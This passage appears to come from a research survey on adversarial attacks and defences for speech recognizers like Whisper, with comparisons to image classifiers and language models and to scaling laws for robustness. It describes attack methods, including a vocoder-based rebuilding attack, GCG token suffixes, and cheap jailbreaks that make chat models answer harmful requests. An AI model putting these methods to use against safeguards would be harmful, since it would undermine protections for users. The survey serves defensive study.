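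TransferBreaker tries to keep most of this advantage without such a weak spot. For half of its training examples, it follows a mixture of two gradients, one from the public model and one from the model in training, and shifts gradually towards the second over the ten rounds. It also penalizes the distance between the encoder's output for the attacked recording, $h_t(x+\delta)$, and the original model's output for the clean one, $h_b(x)$:

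$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the output. An epoch takes 5.20 hours, more than twelve times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

More than half of TransferBreaker's apparent protection of Whisper comes from secrecy. An attacker with only the public model causes a WER of 24.2%. An attacker who knows the defence and trains a copy on other Polish recordings causes 44.1%, or 48.6% if the copy is trained on the company's own data. An attacker with the actual weights causes 57.5%.

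High white-box error rates also occur without a text-generating decoder like Whisper's. A wav2vec 2.0 model, which has no such decoder, still gets 54.1% of the Polish words wrong after standard adversarial training. Simpler speech tasks are easier to defend. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that recognize a keyword, a command's intent, a speaker or an emotion, built on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the similar model WavLM. They ran four white-box attacks at 30 dB and counted an answer as robust only if it survived all of them.

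An undefended wav2vec 2.0 identified 95.2% of keywords correctly on clean recordings and 5.5% under attack. After full adversarial training, it identified 91.0% and 82.9%. In speaker identification, the training raised accuracy under attack from 0.5% to 53.0%. The noise was somewhat fainter than in the Whisper test, but a more important difference is probably that each of these tasks needs only one decision per recording.

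Mousavi and colleagues also tried to avoid repeating full adversarial training for every task. They train the shared network once, on 100 hours of unlabelled speech, so that an attack changes its internal features as little as possible in any layer. Each task then needs only a small classifier on top. The shared stage takes 18.9 GPU-hours and each task 0.37, while full adversarial training takes 10.7 per task. The method therefore uses less compute in total for two or more tasks. Across the four tasks, the wav2vec 2.0 version averages 50.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 63.0% for full adversarial training.

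Keeping features stable under attack does not guarantee accuracy on clean speech, though. When Mousavi and colleagues dropped the requirement that clean features stay close to the original network's, attacks moved the features even less, but clean accuracy was 18.7 points lower. A network can become less sensitive to attacks by losing sensitivity to speech in general. To prevent this, TransferBreaker compares attacked speech with the original model's features.

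### Rebuilding the recording instead of adding noise

All of the defended recognizers learned from small changes to the samples of a recording. The main result of *Beyond Waveform Robustness* is an attack that makes a different kind of change. It uses two existing networks: an encoder $E$ (WavLM), which turns speech into features, and a vocoder $V$, which turns such features back into sound. The attack changes the features slightly and synthesizes a new recording:

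$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x)+\delta\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \le 0.1\,\lVert E(x)\rVert$$

Each of the 50 optimization rounds follows gradients back through the public Whisper small model, the vocoder and the features, and the whole process takes about ten seconds per recording. One penalty discourages features that change abruptly over time, and another discourages sound with too much high-frequency energy.

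The new recordings cause a WER of 75.4% on undefended Whisper small and 71.3% on the adversarially trained version. This defence reduced WER by 52 points against PGD but by only 4 points here, even though in both cases the attacker did not use the defended model. The other three variants of adversarial training leave WER at 67% or higher.

Synthesis alone doesn't explain the errors, because the WER was only 6.6% when the experiment left out the part of the objective that attacks Whisper. Human listeners got only 5.47% of the words in the attacked recordings wrong. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of original and attacked recordings to be indistinguishable, and found no noticeable distortion in 92% of the attacked recordings they heard alone. The panel was small, but its judgments support the claim that the attack preserves the speech for a listener.

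The defence misses these recordings because waves that sound nearly the same can have very different samples. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond puts every peak where a trough was, so the difference between the two waves has twice the amplitude of the tone. Measured as added noise, that difference gives an SNR of −6 dB, yet a listener hears the same tone. A vocoder only has to produce a wave that sounds like the original, so its output can lie far outside the small ball around $x$ that adversarial training searches, even before the attacker changes any features.

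The network is trained to reduce the loss only inside the ball, so any protection outside it depends on how well the network generalizes. Training on attacks from the public model showed a milder form of this dependence, since the narrower set of perturbations gave better protection within the set and worse outside it. Describing a recognizer as "adversarially robust" is therefore incomplete without saying which changes it is robust to.

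A defender could add rebuilt recordings to the training data. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* suggests defences that take features into account but doesn't test any. Attacking 100,000 recordings once would take about 280 GPU-hours at ten seconds per recording, and the perturbations would go out of date as the model's weights changed. Protection against one encoder and vocoder also might not extend to others. People tolerate many changes to speech, including different voices, speeds and rooms, and nobody has a formula for the full set of recordings that a listener would transcribe the same way.

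### Does adversarial training help with ordinary noise?

Olivier and Raj end their paper on Whisper with the conjecture that adversarial training might give speech recognizers Whisper's tolerance of unfamiliar recordings with less data, because adversarially robust models often generalize better to new domains.

Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) had already tried something similar for speech in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*. To improve accuracy in natural noise, they trained a small network that labels short frames of sound. They perturbed its input features, the energies in 40 frequency bands, with one gradient step that moved each value up or down by the same amount. They tested the network on Aurora-4, a set of read newspaper sentences with added noise and microphone changes.

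| Test condition | WER, ordinary training | WER, with adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.21% | 3.51% |
| Noise | 6.08% | 5.84% |
| Different microphone | 6.41% | 5.79% |
| Noise and different microphone | 18.11% | 14.75% |
| Average over all recordings | 11.05% | 9.49% |

The ordinary training data already included noisy speech, so the gain is in addition to any from conventional augmentation. The WER fell from 30.55% to 28.82% on CHiME-4, which consists of recordings made on a tablet in buses, cafés and streets.

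Sun and colleagues also tested whether random perturbations of the same size would work as well. When a second network trained on clean speech guided the training, random perturbations lowered the average WER from 9.70% to 9.48%, while adversarial ones lowered it to 8.50%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. A possible reason for the larger gains with a different microphone is that a microphone strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. On the logarithmic scale usual for such features, this adds a nearly constant amount to each band, much like the perturbations in training.

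The benefit seems to depend on what one perturbs. In 2023, Qi, Chen and colleagues, in *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned a pretrained recognizer on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and tested it on eight other datasets. They report that perturbing the waveform barely changed the average WER, which was 36.47% without adversarial training and 36.24% with it. Perturbing an internal representation of the speech sounds instead lowered it to 35.18%. Their full method, which also guides the perturbations using copies of each recording altered with noise, echo or changes of pitch, reached 32.58%. Accuracy on LibriSpeech stayed the same.

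The eight separate results for waveform perturbations average 35.0% WER, not the reported 36.24%, so this method may have helped more than the paper's comparison suggests. Much of the full method's lead comes from CHiME-4, where its WER is 32.7%, compared with 46.1% for waveform perturbations. But ordinary augmentation with noise and echo already brings WER there down to 35.7%. Using recalculated averages over all eight datasets, the full method beats ordinary augmentation by about 1.4 points. Adversarial training seems to add some benefit here, though less than the headline figures imply.

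Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper with either ordinary fine-tuning or TransferBreaker, then compared the two on Polish recordings with background chatter at 15 dB and on recordings compressed with a mobile phone codec. MMS is a CTC model for more than 1,000 languages.

| Model | Training | Clean WER | WER with chatter | WER with phone compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | ordinary | 9.6% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
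| Whisper medium | TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | ordinary | 12.2% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | TransferBreaker | 16.8% | 20.7% | 25.1% |
| MMS | ordinary | 8.9% | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| MMS | TransferBreaker | 10.7% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

With TransferBreaker, background chatter and compression add fewer errors in all three models, but the error rate without them is higher. For Whisper in chatter, the two effects roughly cancel, and the defended model ends up slightly worse than the undefended one. On compressed speech, it improves by 2.2 points. The other two models, which tolerate chatter less well to begin with, improve in both conditions. Adversarial training may therefore help less when a recognizer has already learned to cope with chatter from web audio.

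The experiment doesn't show that the adversarial part of the training caused these gains, because the models fine-tuned normally saw no added noise. Random noise of the same strength might have helped as much. Sun and colleagues ran that control on a small network in 2018. Repeating it on Whisper would require fine-tuning only one more model, with a fraction of the compute that adversarial training takes.

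## Would more data or larger models bring adversarial robustness?

Nafez and colleagues made Whisper harder to attack by adversarially training it on only 30 hours of Polish speech, so adversarial training on far more data might close the rest of the gap. Developers already train larger models on more data, but without adversarial training, more data has brought little resistance to attack and larger models help only sometimes. Both help much more reliably when training includes attacks, but progress is slow and attackers also benefit from extra compute.

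### When one example is enough for accuracy but not for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a robust classifier can need far more training data than an accurate one. Their model has two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input is a noisy copy of a fixed pattern $\theta$ or of its negative:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \lVert\theta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

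The noise $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in a high-dimensional input it is much stronger than the pattern in any one coordinate. The learner averages its $n$ training examples, after flipping the sign of those from the negative class, and uses the result as its weights:

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

Without an attack, a single example is enough for an error rate of at most 1%. If an attacker can change each of the $d$ coordinates by up to a small constant $\epsilon$, the same rule reaches 1% error when the number of examples $n$ is at least a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. No other learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every algorithm has an expected error rate of almost one half under attack.

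The square root comes from noise in the weights. After $n$ examples, each weight equals the true value plus an error of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. These errors mostly cancel on a new input without an attack, but an attacker who knows the weights can make them add up and move the score by about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The average score of a correct answer is $d$, so keeping it positive under attack requires $n$ to be at least about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

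For an input the size of ten seconds of audio, $d$ is 160,000. If every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, $\sigma = 13$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the perturbation is about 34 dB below the signal, close to the louder attacks on Whisper. A classifier trained on one example then misclassifies about 1% of ordinary inputs and almost 100% of attacked ones. With seven examples, it misclassifies half of the attacked inputs, and with 14, about 1%.

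For speech, the theorem shows that success on ordinary recordings is no evidence that a recognizer has had enough data to be robust. It can't be used to calculate how many hours would be enough, because it covers a choice between two classes of Gaussian data, which is very different from transcribing speech. The need for data also depends heavily on the kind of input. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every coordinate is 1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. A similar rounding step helped networks that read handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but not networks that classify colour photographs. Audio samples take many values, so there is no obvious way to round a perturbation away.

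There is also little reason to think that more audio alone would make Whisper robust to attacks. In the Gaussian model, the learner becomes robust without ever seeing an attack. It averages its training examples, and more data brings it closer to the most accurate weights, which are also robust. If speech worked this way, a modest multiple of the data should have made a large difference. Whisper small was trained on about 700 times as much audio as LibriSpeech contains, but it did hardly any better under attack than SpeechBrain's model, although the two also differ in other ways. The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe would explain why speech doesn't behave like the Gaussian model.

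### The same extra images with two kinds of training

Schmidt and colleagues also ran experiments on photographs, this time with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their network learned to classify its 50,000 training images correctly even under attack. Much of this robustness did not carry over to new images, where the network got 87% right without an attack and only 47% with one. They then trained networks on increasingly large parts of a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers. Ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

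This is evidence that more data helps adversarial training. It is weak evidence about ordinary training, because Schmidt and colleagues report the best of several networks for each amount of data, and the network that did best under attack had nearly always been trained against the largest perturbations.

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10 and used a method called robust self-training.

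1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Let it guess a label for every unlabelled image.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on all the images, treating the guesses as correct.

Ordinary self-training is the same but without attacks in the last step. The attacks in the table may change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

| Training | Extra images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, strongest attack |
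|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (an earlier method, TRADES) | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

Ordinary training on eleven times as many images produced an excellent classifier with no resistance to adversarial attacks. Adding the extra images to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 7 points and accuracy on unaltered images by almost 5.

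OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3 mostly on transcripts generated by large-v2, a form of ordinary self-training. Carmon and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect adversarial robustness from this method, and large-v3-turbo failed badly under attack.

Their result is more encouraging for adversarially training a recognizer on web audio, because imperfect transcripts may be a minor obstacle. On the house-number images, replacing the guessed labels with the correct ones raised accuracy under attack by at most one point, so most of the benefit came from the images themselves.

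Irrelevant data could be a larger problem. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to pick images resembling CIFAR-10 from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. In their extension of the Gaussian model, if only half of the unlabelled inputs are relevant to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs, or four times as many inputs in total.

### CLIP and the parallel in images

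Vision researchers had already asked whether models that are robust to artificial changes are also robust to new datasets. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. The artificial conditions included blur, simulated fog, altered styles and PGD attacks. The natural ones used unmodified photographs from other sources, such as a second test set collected in the same way as the original.

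Accuracy on the original test set, $\text{acc}_1$, predicts accuracy on a natural shift, $\text{acc}_2$, very well. Taori and colleagues fitted this relation, $\beta$, to 78 ordinary models, so effective robustness here is

$$\rho = \text{acc}_2 - \beta(\text{acc}_1)$$

Robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, predicted effective robustness weakly at best. Adversarially trained models were a partial exception on video. When scored on their worst prediction among neighbouring, nearly identical frames, they had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training also made them less accurate in general. Among models with one common architecture, it lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second.

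Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only measure that helped on several kinds of natural shift, and it didn't always work. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points of effective robustness. Two networks were trained on the same 300 million pictures at Google, and one gained 1.1 points while the other lost 0.2.

CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, later made much larger gains. Like Whisper, it was trained on material that already had text attached, in this case captioned images from the web. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a horse", and CLIP picks the one that fits best. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested possible reasons for CLIP's robustness and ruled out the number of images, the use of language and the training loss as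 main causes. Changing where the images came from made a substantial difference. Variety seems to explain CLIP's natural robustness better than quantity, much as the OLMoASR experiments suggest for English speech beyond the first tens of thousands of hours.

CLIP is nevertheless easy to attack. As *Robust CLIP* (2024) explains, the model turns the image and each caption into vectors, $\phi(x)$ and $\psi(t_k)$, and chooses the class

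$$\arg\max_k\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\ \psi(t_k)\big)$$

An attacker who has the weights can turn an image's vector towards a wrong caption with a small change to the pixels. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, found that imperceptible perturbations greatly reduce CLIP's otherwise high accuracy on tasks it wasn't trained for. They then fine-tuned it on attacked images, using the captions as a guide, and accuracy under attack rose by more than 31 points on average across 16 datasets.

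Whisper's pattern therefore has a close precedent in a model for another medium, with a different architecture and loss. This makes an explanation specific to audio, or to decoders that generate text, less likely.

### Larger models and more images without adversarial training

One large comparison seems to contradict all this. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack, fell on average by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data and 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

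Their fitted line for data is

$$\text{attack success rate} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of images})$$

This gives 36% at 1.2 million images and 23% at 22 billion. Even this drop overstates the effect of the data, because the models with more data also tended to be larger, which the line doesn't correct for. How the developers selected the images also mattered a great deal. DINOv2, which was trained on a carefully curated collection, had the lowest success rate at 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as much data only came close.

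The more serious problem is that none of the attacks Zimmerli and colleagues tested uses the model's gradients. They used random noise, semi-transparent geometric masks, pasted objects, simulated bad weather and changes of artistic style, most of which would count as natural or random disturbances in the tests on Whisper. The study is good evidence that scale helps with unfamiliar images, but it doesn't show that scale helps against perturbations computed to fool the model.

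The results are very different for optimized attacks. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, nearly all the models without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks. Critics object that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect, and *Beyond Accuracy* used a milder test so that it could still tell the models apart. But if ordinary scaling gave substantial protection, more of these models would probably have stayed above 10%.

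The most systematic evidence on model size comes from language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned the models into classifiers that, for example, detect spam or judge whether a film review is positive. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the text. In each round, it uses gradients to find promising replacements for individual added tokens and keeps the best one.

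On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. The trend was even weaker in Qwen2.5, though its models covered a narrower range of sizes.

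Larger Whisper models tend to be harder to attack, and the regression in Speech Robust Bench found a similar trend. Both results fit this mixed record, in which a larger model is often somewhat more robust, but not reliably so on a particular task. Howe and colleagues also mention game-playing systems that are better than any human and still lose to simple attacks, so even extreme skill doesn't guarantee robustness.

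### Scaling up adversarial training on images

The case for scale is much stronger when training includes attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how far scale improves robustness in this setting. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images from seven image generators of varying quality, perturbing each training image with ten steps of PGD.

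They then fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of images $D$:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, leaving only the constant $E$ at unlimited scale. Poorer images raise both $B$ and $E$, so a developer can't fully make up for bad data by generating more of it. With good images, it is most efficient to enlarge the model and the dataset at about the same rate.

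Following this plan, they trained a network on 500 million images. It got 73.71% right under AutoAttack, compared with the previous record of about 71%, and 93.68% right without an attack. They also showed that earlier researchers had made their models too large for their datasets. A network less than a third the size of an earlier leading model, trained with the same compute, did about one percentage point better under attack.

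Further gains seem to require an enormous amount of compute. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time. That is close to a billion times the compute of their best model, and the task is only to sort very small images into ten classes. An extrapolation this long is uncertain, but scaling alone would be practical only if the estimate were too high by many orders of magnitude.

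The explanation for the 90% ceiling is that many attacked images no longer showed what their labels said. In some, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition, and in others it had made the image look convincingly like a different class. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming that people would get all the others right, they estimated human accuracy at 90.46%. With GPT-4 as an additional judge, the team classed 727 images as invalid because they no longer matched their labels. Excluding those images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

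The panel was only three people, all of whom work on the project, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Still, the finding matters for speech because this ceiling probably wouldn't apply there. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and a change of 8 steps in every colour value can alter what they show. At 40 dB, noise leaves the words in a recording perfectly clear. A recognizer could therefore in principle get nearly everything right under such an attack, and any shortfall would be due to the model.

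Two years later, Bartoldson and colleagues' network still held the CIFAR-10 record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it first on RobustBench, the public ranking of models by adversarial robustness. On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a leading model with 78.80% accuracy on ordinary images and 62.12% under attack. It also finds that adversarially trained models are still substantially less accurate on ordinary images than normally trained models of the same architecture.

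Varied data may reduce that loss of accuracy. Of the 30 robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench*, 29 used no images beyond the standard training set. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead trained a version of CLIP adversarially on diverse web data, from pre training onwards. This model matches or beats undefended CLIP models on ordinary images. Versions of CLIP that received only a short round of adversarial fine-tuning did much worse, and two of them lost about 50 and 45 points on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that an ordinary network had misclassified. On a set of car photographs, the model trained adversarially from the start was almost seven times as accurate under attack as the next best model.

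This is the closest experiment to one that nobody has reported for Whisper, adversarial training on the full range of web data instead of on a few dozen hours at the end of training. It suggests that the short fine-tuning may partly explain the accuracy lost in the Polish experiments, but not that the resulting model would be immune to attack.

### Do attackers gain as much from extra compute?

Bartoldson and colleagues gave the defender more compute and kept the attack fixed. Howe and colleagues varied both the defender's compute and the attack's. They adversarially trained their classifiers in rounds, adding 200 newly attacked texts each time, and then ran progressively longer attacks.

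On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each attacked text. But they needed more compute in total, because each round takes more on a larger model.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much compute the attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender spends more. Over the range they tested, this follows roughly

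$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

and for every model size $s$ was below 1. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. When both sides double their compute, the attacker gains.

Larger models shift this balance toward the defender. When defence uses a fixed share of a model's pretraining compute, the share needed for an attack grows with model size. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as an extrapolation, and the defender did not have the advantage in any of their experiments.

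Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the public Pythia data from these experiments under a preregistered plan. The compute needed to push the attack success rate below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much compute for defence but ten times as much for pretraining on the same amount of text, so defence takes a smaller share of the total compute.

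This is probably the best argument that scale will eventually favour the defender. It is consistent with the finding that large models use more defence compute in total, since the total can grow even as the share shrinks. But the estimate is for a fixed attack, and attackers can justify spending more on a larger model because it is a more attractive target. The estimate also comes from a single-author preprint about text classifiers, and the training recipe varied with model size, so I would not apply the exponent to speech.

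A robust model must also resist attacks it wasn't trained on. Howe and colleagues found that training against GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added text token by token. Training on random tokens, which resembles noise augmentation, helped small models somewhat against GCG but helped large ones less. When the attacker placed the added tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large GCG-trained models kept most of their protection, while small ones lost more. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Adversarially trained Whisper failed in a similar way when the attacker rebuilt the recording instead of adding noise to it.

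Scale may also fail to make attacks impractical, because some need little compute even against larger models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much compute it takes to make Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters answer harmful requests. The largest model took much more compute to break with GCG, but it was nearly as vulnerable as the smallest to JailBroken, an attack that needs little compute. Canale's survey of earlier work includes similar results. One study of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters found no link between size and resistance to such attacks within a family. Another found that larger models needed fewer examples of bad behaviour in the prompt before they copied it.

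Attacks on speech recognition can also take little compute per recording. Raina and colleagues' muting sound takes some compute to find, but an attacker needs to find it only once and can then play it before any number of recordings. Increasing the compute needed to find each perturbation therefore does little to prevent this kind of attack.
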